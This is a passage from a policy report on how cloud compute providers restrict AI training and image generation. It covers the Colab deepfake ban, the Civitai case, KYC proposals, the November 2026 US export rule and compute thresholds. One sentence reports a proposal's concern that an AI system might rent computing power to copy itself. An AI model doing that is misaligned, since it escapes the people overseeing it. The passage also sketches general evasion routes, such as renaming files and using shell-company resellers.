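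The rule refers to making deepfakes, which with the programs of that time required training a model. A typical face-swapping program starts from hundreds or thousands of pictures of two people, A and B. It trains one network, the encoder, to reduce any face to a compact description of its expression, angle and lighting, and two others, the decoders, to rebuild each person's face from that description. To put B's face on A's body, the program feeds film of A into the encoder and passes the result to B's decoder. The user has to repeat the training for each new pair of faces, or at least adapt an earlier model. According to The Decoder's *Google bans deepfake training in Colab*, models for high-resolution video quickly need more memory than an ordinary graphics card has, so hobbyists turned to cloud GPUs.

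A developer of DeepFaceLab, the most popular of these programs, noticed the change while trying to train a model. According to TechRadar's *Google is cracking down hard on deepfakes*, a message warned the developer, known as chervonij, that they might be "executing code that is disallowed" and that their future access was at risk. The Decoder reported at the time that users of FaceSwap, a similar rival program, got no such warning.

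This difference suggests that Google was detecting a particular program rather than face-swap training itself. A system that could detect the training from the images or the GPU's behaviour should have caught both. Programs are easy to recognise in a hosted notebook, but users can avoid detection by renaming files or switching to a less familiar program. Input's *Google quietly bans deepfakes on its Colab coding platform* called such bans practically impossible to enforce.

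Google has never explained how the detection works. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch in 2022 that automated systems detect and prohibit many types of abuse, and that describing the systems would help people evade them. Google still declined to give details on its *Frequently Asked Questions* page in October 2026. The secrecy is reasonable against determined abusers, but it means an honest user who receives a warning can't find out which line of code caused it.

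Observers have offered two reasons for the ban. The first is ethical, since people were using face-swapping programs to make pornography of women without their consent, and DeepFaceLab's own project page directed users to a large deepfake pornography forum. The second is that free GPUs are scarce, and long deepfake runs took them from the students and researchers Colab is meant to serve. Matt Tora, who helped develop FaceSwap, favoured the second explanation and told The Decoder that the decision was understandable, though saddening.

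The scarcity explanation fitted the facts of 2022 well. Many other activities on the list, such as mining and password cracking, also use a lot of computing power. The ban covered all deepfakes, including jokes and films made with consent. It appeared only in the list for free users, and The Decoder could not tell whether it applied to paying customers.

By April 2024, the evidence suggested that Google did not restrict deepfakes only because they drained free GPUs. Google prohibited deepfakes for all users, but kept a separate list of restrictions, including one on chess training, that customers could remove by paying. It was also ending free sessions in which people ran image generators through a web interface, and said that the reason was the amount of computing involved and that paying would solve the problem. Google could have offered the same option for deepfakes if computing use had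 been its only concern.

Google's statement does not make its reason for the ban clear. Google told TechCrunch that the ban followed a review of avenues for abuse, but its FAQ also uses "abuse" to describe exploiting Colab's subsidised computing. Scarce computing probably contributed to the original decision, but Google's refusal to let people pay for an exemption suggests that it was also concerned about harm to others or to its reputation.

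In October 2026 Colab still had one set of restrictions for all users and another for free users. Google can change these without notice, so the current page may differ. The bans apply only to machines that Colab manages. Colab's FAQ directs people who want fewer limits to Google Cloud, whose policy forbids non-consensual explicit imagery but does not mention deepfakes in general. A film student making a consensual face-swap could therefore break Colab's rules but comply with Google Cloud's.

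### OctoML and Civitai

OctoML's decision to drop Civitai is the clearest public example of a compute supplier cutting off an AI company over content, though it concerned image generation, not training. Civitai is a website where people share image models and LoRA files and generate pictures. In 2023 it sent users' generation requests to OctoML, which ran AI models for others on machines rented from AWS.

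On 5 December 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that OctoML's staff had said in internal messages that some of the images these users were making "could be categorized as child pornography". The reporters also saw requests for sexual images of real people.

The same day, Civitai blocked requests that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. It also introduced an embedding, a small file that steers an image model towards or away from a subject, to keep children out of pictures with mature themes. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* found from an archived counter that Civitai had applied the embedding to more than 1.4 million images by that evening. The celebrity filter stopped requests for nude pictures of Taylor Swift but let through sexual images of other famous people.

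OctoML initially indicated that it would keep Civitai as a customer, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. OctoML then installed its own filter, which blocked all sexually explicit pictures, including lawful ones of adults. Civitai told its users to complain to OctoML if they thought the filter had blocked them unfairly. By Saturday 9 December, OctoML had ended the relationship, citing its commitment to "the safe and responsible use of AI".

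That same Saturday, Civitai announced that it had found a possible new supplier and that explicit images might return the next day. The episode had lasted four days. OctoML's decision may have been right regardless of its effect, but it interrupted Civitai only briefly because many other companies could do the same work. A later section considers whether this makes such restrictions pointless.

OctoML could filter the pictures because it ran the models, and every request and image passed through its software. A company that had only rented Civitai a GPU instance would not have seen either. AWS, which owned the machines, was two steps removed from the people typing the requests. Neither 404 Media nor Engadget describes any action by AWS, although AWS's policy prohibits customers from letting others use its services for such material.

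Press coverage also put pressure on OctoML. Its staff had discussed the images internally before 5 December, but the company installed its filter and ended the contract only after the press published their messages. A provider that knows about a violation may still not act, especially when the customer pays well.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit in September 2025 did not concern training either, but it is relevant because Microsoft says it made the decision without reading the customer's content.

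In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review and brought in an outside law firm.

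On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said that privacy commitments prevented Microsoft from looking at the customer's data, so the reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. These records supported parts of the reporting, including details about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry.

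The method worked because the reporters had already told Microsoft what to look for. A provider can use storage records to confirm that a customer has an unusually large archive in the Netherlands, but not to find out that the archive contains phone calls. A provider could investigate a report about a large training run in much the same way, since the order would leave contracts, invoices and emails with engineers. A small fine-tune on a single rented GPU might leave no business records except a receipt.

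The timing also resembled that of the Civitai case. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article, several weeks before Microsoft disabled the services, and planned to transfer it to AWS.

### Suspensions over training itself

Public cases of a provider cutting off a customer because of a training run are rare. The nearest example is the Colab warnings of 2022, but the reports describe users receiving a message and don't mention anyone losing an account.

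Another case, which 404 Media reported in December 2025, concerned training data. Mark Russo, an app developer, was working on software that detects nude images and uploaded a widely used research dataset called NudeNet to Google Drive. Unknown to Russo, the dataset contained CSAM, and Google disabled his account. Google acted on files in its storage service, and no GPU rental was involved. The case also shows how badly such a measure can hurt someone building a lawful tool, since Russo lost access to years of email and to the services behind his apps.

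Providers may have suspended customers over training without the cases becoming public. Heim and colleagues found that providers routinely close accounts. Providers seldom publish the reasons, and a customer caught training an abuse-image generator has good reason to keep quiet. Police may also ask a provider not to discuss an investigation. However, automated systems can detect most of the abuse that Google describes to its customers without analyzing a model, and prohibited fine-tuning on an ordinary GPU instance would not set off any of the alerts Google lists.

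## Checking who the customer is

Most customers can rent GPUs by giving the provider little more than a name, an email address and a card number. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the provider verifies who the customer is, and sometimes who owns it, before or during the rental. These checks work best against customers whom the law bars from renting, because their identity is what makes the rental illegal. They reveal little about what a permitted customer is training. American officials and companies have debated since 2023 whether to make KYC compulsory for cloud providers, and in November 2026 the US government adopted an export rule that many data centres abroad will struggle to follow without KYC checks.

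### Identity, ownership and purpose

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where they help keep criminals and sanctioned companies from moving money. A full check covers the customer's identity, ownership and declared purpose.

The provider checks identity to establish who holds the account. It might compare a person's passport with a live photograph, or look a company up in an official register, and then search for the name on sanctions lists. These checks don't show what the customer is training, but if police later find an illegal model, the provider can tell them who rented the machine. A customer who knows this may hesitate to train one.

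A customer's beneficial owners are the people or companies that ultimately own or control it. American banks have typically looked for anyone who holds a quarter or more of a company. Suppose a firm registered in Singapore six months ago orders 2,000 GPUs, and its only shareholder is a holding company that belongs to a Chinese AI developer. The Singapore firm passes an identity check because it exists. The provider learns about the developer only if it also checks who owns the holding company. An ownership check adds almost nothing for a very large training run by a famous laboratory, because the provider's sales staff have been negotiating with the laboratory for months.

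Declared purpose is what the customer says it will do with the machines. It is the only part of the check that concerns the model, and the easiest to fake. It still has some value because the provider can compare it with the order. An order of 1,000 GPUs for a student project would give the provider reason to call the customer, but an order of one GPU for portrait photography would not. A false answer may also give the provider grounds to close the account without proving a crime.

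Banks can check customers more easily than GPU providers can. A bank can see the amount, date and recipient of a suspicious payment, so it can compare what a customer says with what the customer does. A provider that rents out plain GPU instances can check only how much compute the customer uses.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) was the most detailed early proposal for customer checks by cloud providers. At the time, US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but let them rent the same chips over the internet, and no law required American providers to verify customers before giving them access.

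The scheme would apply only to customers who use more than a set amount of computing, which providers could check from their billing records. The government would adjust this threshold as training became more efficient. Providers would have to collect information about customers above the threshold, look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report any customer who fitted a high-risk profile drawn up by the government. They would also need to cooperate, because a customer could otherwise stay under the threshold with each provider by splitting its computing among several.

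Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting to Chinese companies. They argued that a ban would give up the main advantage of renting over selling, which is that a provider can cut a customer off at any moment. It would also cost American providers business and encourage Chinese companies to find other suppliers or build their own. But if the worry is that the wrong customer will obtain even one powerful model, cutting that customer off helps only if somebody recognises the danger before the training ends.

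Egan and Heim designed the scheme for the most capable models and acknowledged that it would miss others. Someone who rents one GPU for an afternoon would fall below the threshold, so the provider would have no duty to check them. Egan and Heim also anticipated that an AI system might try to rent computing power to copy itself, and they suggested that providers make sure whoever opens an account is a legitimate legal entity.

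### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that included much of this. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including the beneficial owners of foreign companies, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and certify each year that their procedures worked. Americans would have been exempt, but providers would first have had to establish that a customer was American.

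A separate part would have required a provider to report to the department any transaction it knew of in which a foreign customer was training, or could train, a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. This duty applied only to very large models, unlike the identity checks, which covered foreign customers of any size.

The proposal appears never to have become a binding rule. In December 2024, The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) still described it as a proposal that the department might update before the end of the year. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that the reports on training were based on. The identity checks were based on an older order from the last days of Trump's first term, which the revocation did not affect, so the department may still be able to revive them. Microsoft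 was asking for compulsory checks in December 2026, which suggests that there was still no general duty to carry them out.

### Two bills and Microsoft's request

Congress has considered both voluntary and mandatory approaches. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would allow providers to report voluntarily. Permission alone could help, because providers may worry that sharing customer records would break a contract or a privacy law. But the providers with the weakest checks would have the least information to report and would be the least willing to share it.

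The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, whereas export law was written for goods that cross a border. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), and the Senate received a matching bill, S. 3519. The bill mainly grants power and would leave the details to later regulations. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, nonetheless tells companies to expect to have to verify customers and document individual transactions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also concludes that the Act would require more KYC-style checks.

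Microsoft wanted a legal duty before either bill existed. Its president, Brad Smith, called for KYC in AI in 2023 and again on 8 December 2026, when the company published a policy paper. Microsoft wants Congress to pass AI safety legislation in early 2027 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Microsoft Urges Congress to Pass AI Safety Legislation in Early 2027*). KYC for cloud providers falls under one of the paper's five requests, as listed in Giella (2026), *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*.

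Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that providers identify who is obtaining "frontier-scale compute" or special access to high-risk AI capabilities, and who ultimately controls that access. Providers would then watch for activity that indicates a hijacked account, evasion or serious misuse. This continued monitoring matters because a customer that passes the check at sign-up can later sell its access. Microsoft also wants governments to agree on minimum standards for verifying customers and their owners, so that a customer rejected in one country cannot turn to a country with laxer rules.

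The company describes these measures as "risk-based", meaning that scrutiny rises with the danger. In the paper's summary, large-scale computing power triggers the checks, so a small fine-tune on an ordinary GPU would probably not trigger them. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) gave the request a narrower aim, presenting it chiefly as a way to hinder rivals of the United States such as China. It also reported Smith's view that KYC could add protection where models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. The developer of such a model cannot choose its users, but a user who wants to run or retrain it on a large scale usually has to rent the hardware.

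Microsoft would also gain commercially if every competitor had to do the same checks, because it already has a large compliance department, which a small GPU host lacks. This helps to explain why a provider would ask for regulation that other companies regard as a burden, but it is no reason to reject the idea.

### The export rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, US export law generally did not treat renting out computing power as an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The Bureau held that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent remote access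 to one in Malaysia. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that the Chinese company iFlyTek got access to Nvidia's A100 chips by renting through third parties.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the Bureau collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The text uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI, as an executive order told agencies to do, but the rule covers ordinary AI chips.

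The rule does not license rentals directly. It controls the chips, and makes a licence depend on whom the data centre serves. It works as follows:

1. A company wants to export advanced AI chips, send them on from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. Servers built around the chips count too.
2. The chips are going to a data centre that will give computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.
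3. The amount of computing power is "significant", which the rule sets at more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), in one data centre or across several linked ones.
4. The company moving the chips has "knowledge" of all this at the time.
5. If these conditions hold, the company needs a licence, and the Bureau decides each application case by case.

The embargo list includes more than 20 countries, among them China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). In practice the rule mostly affects China, which has many more AI developers than the others.

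In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer it when somebody ignores facts they have or deliberately avoids learning them. A chip seller that never asks a data centre about its customers therefore takes a risk. A seller that asks, receives convincing but false papers and has no reason for suspicion probably lacks knowledge, and would then need no licence under this part of the rule. The Bureau expects data centres and exporters to do "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership. KYC is therefore the way to avoid blame under the rule, although the rule doesn't list documents that every cloud customer must show.

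If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant amount to a Chinese company, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, needs a licence at that point. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale.

Data centres that were already providing such services when the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence to continue. Those that do not may "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a data centre that needs to buy new chips every year or two.

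### Headquarters, whatever the model does

The rule's test is where the customer has its headquarters. A Chinese weather service that rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand to forecast typhoons is over the limit, so the data centre needs a licence. A French company that rents the same machines to train a cyberattack model does not trigger this control. A Chinese customer who rents one GPU to make an illegal image generator does not trigger it either, although that customer may be committing a crime under other laws.

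The licence requirement has one exception based on use, for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. The Bureau says that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The customer's stated purpose therefore matters again. A Chinese video company might rent 5,000 GPUs for recommendations and use some at night to train a language model. Both kinds of work run on the same chips, so the data centre would need more than a signed form to be confident that the exception applies.

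The rule also appears not to cover foreign customers' remote use of chips inside the United States. It controls chips that leave the country or are transferred between parties abroad, and neither happens when a Chinese company logs in to use a chip in a Virginia data centre. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows but does not completely reverse the Bureau's old position on cloud computing. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau clearer power over this kind of remote use.

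### How many chips make a significant amount

TPP measures how fast chips can calculate. For one chip, it is the top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying speed by bit length compensates for this. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the score is the same. These are "dense" speeds, meaning they exclude a shortcut that skips zeros and lets manufacturers advertise a figure twice as high.

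Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives a limit of just under 758 H100s, so a data centre can rent up to 757 to Chinese companies without crossing it.

Newer chips reach the limit sooner. The B200, from Nvidia's following generation, does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 36,000. Export law uses whichever bit length gives the highest score, which for the B300 is 4-bit, at about 15,000 trillion operations per second.

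| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 8 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

The speeds are approximate and differ slightly between versions of the same chip. Nvidia sells B300s in racks of 72, so two racks are within the limit and three are over it. A large training run with 20,000 H100s would use about 26 times the limit.

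TPP measures speed, so the limit does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A customer who rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds it, but one who rents 700 for a year does not, despite getting about 45 times as much computing. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with a similar top speed. At that rate, 757 H100s could complete the same run in about five months. Leading developers now use far more computing, so a Chinese company under the limit could still train useful models but could not keep up with the frontier.

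It is also unclear whether a data centre should count each customer's chips separately or add them together. The Bureau's introduction refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" from an embargoed country and in another to "companies". A data centre that supplies ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would need a licence if the limit applies to their combined total, but not if it applies to each customer. Morrison Foerster's lawyers advise the industry to raise this question in its comments to the Bureau.

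The rule counts data centres as one if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single unit. This prevents a customer from spreading one big training run over several nearby buildings with 700 chips in each. But many ordinary clouds also share work between sites, so a provider with a dozen regions may have to count its Chinese customers in all of them together. Morrison Foerster suggests that such providers consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest.

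### The May 2025 guidance on military training

An earlier policy statement by the same Bureau, issued in May 2025, does address what the model is for. The Bureau warned that existing export controls may require a licence when a company knows that someone will use advanced chips to train an AI model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, on behalf of a party headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau. The warning covered chips a company was about to export to a foreign cloud provider and chips the provider already had.

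It also covered services provided by Americans, which US law restricts even when no chip is shipped. An American provider that knowingly helps a Chinese military intelligence agency train a model may need a licence wherever the machines are. This requirement has no minimum number of chips and covers some rentals inside the United States that the November rule apparently does not.

The guidance is weak because a customer's purpose is much harder to establish than the location of its headquarters. A model that finds ships in satellite pictures can help a coastguard or a navy, and the training looks the same to the provider. An intelligence agency is also unlikely to order under its own name. The guidance therefore works mainly when the provider has another reason for suspicion, such as a customer that shares an address with a military institute. The November rule instead uses headquarters and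 quantity, which are easier to judge, but many harmless projects will need a licence as a result.

### First effects

In early December 2026, the rule was less than three weeks old, and existing services had more than two months left of their 90 days. Most of the early evidence is about what people expect to happen. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November 2026 that Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely loses access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

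That would be a large effect, but the rule alone would not make things that bad, because Moonshot could still rent below the limit and data centres can apply for licences to serve it above the limit. The company also has an interest in how dependent on American chips Washington thinks it is, though it is not obvious whether it would rather seem more dependent or less. The number of licences the Bureau has granted will be a better test, and that will become clear after February.

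The first effect on cloud companies is legal work. Morrison Foerster advises data centre operators to review their customer checks, contracts and supply chains promptly. It also objects to the Bureau's "contestable" statements about whether some earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful. Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may now wonder if they are in trouble for deals they made years ago.

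A second part of the rule affects providers in Southeast Asia and Brazil regardless of who their customers are. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that chips will be sent on elsewhere. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian provider therefore has to wait for a licence to buy chips that an American competitor can install in Malaysia without one, which may push local customers towards American clouds.

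### Resellers and shell companies

The hardest customers to check are those who rent through somebody else. For example, a data centre in Malaysia might rent 3,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which divides them among 30 small companies. One Chinese developer might own five of these companies through different holding companies. If each of the five has 200 GPUs, the developer has 1,000 H100s in total, well over the limit.

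The data centre's records show one customer, in Singapore, while the reseller's show five unrelated firms, none of them near the limit. To find any link between the five, the reseller would have to trace the owners of all 30 companies and compare the results. It would then have to tell the data centre. It has little incentive to do so, because the work costs money, the five firms pay their bills, and the data centre may use the reseller's customer list to approach those customers directly.

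The rule formally covers this arrangement because it applies to indirect access. The data centre can protect itself by writing KYC duties into its contract with the reseller and demanding evidence that the reseller carries them out. A refusal is a warning sign, and the data centre takes a risk if it ignores it. But if the reseller lies skilfully, the developer still gets its 1,000 GPUs, even though the data centre may have done nothing wrong.

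Shell companies are cheap to set up, and many countries' registers either do not record the real owners or do not verify them. A new company can also rent a few GPUs for months to build a good history before it places a large order. Checks at sign-up will miss this, which is a good argument for Microsoft's proposal to keep monitoring customers afterwards. Payment and login records can help a reseller spot linked accounts. Five supposedly separate firms that pay from one bank account, or log in from the same office in Hangzhou, are probably one customer.

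Sometimes it is unclear which country a company belongs to, even when the company hides nothing. A start-up founded in Beijing might move its head office and staff to Singapore. If it has no Chinese parent, it may then fall outside the headquarters test, even though its founders, investors and models are unchanged. Accounts differ on where Megaspeed, a company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres, belongs. Johnson describes it as Chinese, while earlier press reports placed it in Singapore and traced its origins to a Chinese gaming company. It reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to the resulting scandal.

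US officials have also tried to make the buyer of the chips do the checking. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on licensed chip sales to China requires the company that receives the chips to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. The US government therefore relies on Chinese data centres to turn away these customers, and it has few ways to inspect the data centres.

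The Bureau relies partly on pressure in dealing with third countries. It says it will look for governments that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a temporary stop to chip exports. Malaysia or Singapore could then decide to police shell companies more closely. Neither the threat nor the rule gives a provider any reason to investigate a customer who rents a single GPU under their real name.

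## Compute thresholds and the small runs below them

Since 2023, governments have written several AI rules that apply only when training a model takes more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), called a compute threshold. Cloud providers can usually tell when a customer is near a threshold because they bill by the chip and the hour. This helps with very large training runs, but fine-tuning a model to make fake nudes or abuse images takes so little computing that no workable threshold could cover it.

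### Why laws count operations

A law based on compute can require a risk assessment before training starts, as Belfield (2025) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, because a developer can estimate the size of a run from its plans. A lawmaker worried about dangerous AI would probably rather regulate models by what they can do, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also value compute as an objective measure. Two engineers who count the operations in a run should get roughly the same answer, even if they disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The law firm Cravath (2026) adds that a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty for companies.

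A threshold also leaves most developers unaffected. Belfield writes that only a few companies can carry out the largest runs, and only once or twice a year, and counts this light burden among the approach's main advantages.

Compute is only a proxy for danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold draws a sharp line. A model just below the line is about as risky as one just above it.

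Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. Developers keep using more compute, which is a reason to raise the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. But training methods also keep improving, which is a reason to lower it. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years.

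### The thresholds of 2026

| Rule or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" models | 10²⁵ | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Indicative, not binding |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | Enacted; California's in force since January 2026 |
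| South Korea | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10²⁵, plus a financial test | Published in June 2026 |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a small model of that kind might still be dangerous. It also required reports on computing clusters that had fast internal networks and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in under twelve days. President Trump later revoked the order, and Congress has not replaced it.

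The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that is just as capable as those above it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking these rules.

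The lower EU figure, 10²³ FLOP, helps decide whether a model is "general-purpose". A model above it that generates language, or turns text into images or video, normally counts. Its developer has lighter duties, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts looked at eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion weights, which took 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

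California, New York and Illinois define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Many duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. Those developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. South Korea places extra duties on developers of systems that reach the same threshold, according to Intelligibberish's *International AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). Britain has no such threshold and relies on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute.

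None of the three state laws requires cloud providers to report customers who exceed the compute threshold. California came close with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill would have put duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers.

The American numbers may change. A bipartisan draft bill from two House members would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, and would instead give large developers federal duties on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for companies that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It accepts that lawmakers may eventually need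 a threshold based on capabilities.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden small developers and favour rich ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times the threshold. His objection is a good one against a rule based on compute alone, but weaker against Anthropic's version, because few small developers would meet the financial test.

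Some proposals for international treaties set much lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals, four of which specify thresholds. The strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require licensing or monitoring for runs from 10²² FLOP and for any cluster as powerful as 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

### Estimating the size of a run

The European Commission (2025) guidelines describe two ways to estimate training compute, one from the model's design and one from the hardware.

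The design-based estimate for a language model uses a simple rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights, also called parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Two are used to produce the model's output, when the model multiplies the weight by a number and adds the result to a sum. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The rule ignores some smaller calculations, but it is usually accurate enough to show which side of a threshold a run is on.

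For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

These are roughly the figures for Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. The run is a little under two-thirds of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and about a sixteenth of the American 10²⁶ threshold. Meta's largest model that year had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the EU threshold but below the American one.

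For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the rule should count only those weights, because they determine how much computation the chips do. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting 37 billion parameters gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU line, while counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵, far above it.

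The hardware-based estimate takes the maximum that a provider can work out from its billing records and multiplies it by the share of top speed that the chips achieved:

training FLOP = chips × seconds × top speed × share of top speed achieved

Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, is often around 40% in large runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 4.4 million GPU-hours, or about three months on 2,000 H100s.

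Utilisation can determine whether a training run crosses a compute threshold. Twenty thousand H100s rented for ninety days could do at most 1.5 × 10²⁶ 16-bit operations, enough to cross the American threshold. At 40% utilisation they would do about 6 × 10²⁵, which crosses only the EU's. The provider could tell that this customer needed a closer look, but it would need readings from the chips, or figures from the customer, to know which laws applied.

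Regulators could also check the two methods against each other, since the developer knows N and D and the provider knows the hardware, but they currently make little use of this. Ansari found that the EU, the US order and Britain's voluntary scheme all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

### A fine-tune of fifteen minutes

The same arithmetic gives a very different result for a LoRA file. Suppose someone trains one for 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card that can do 10¹⁴ operations per second:

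900 seconds × 10¹⁴ operations per second = 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

This is the most the card could do, and the true figure is probably well below it. Rounded up to 10¹⁷, this maximum is a hundred million times smaller than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, a billion times smaller than 10²⁶, and about a hundred thousand times smaller than the 10²² threshold in the strictest treaty proposal.

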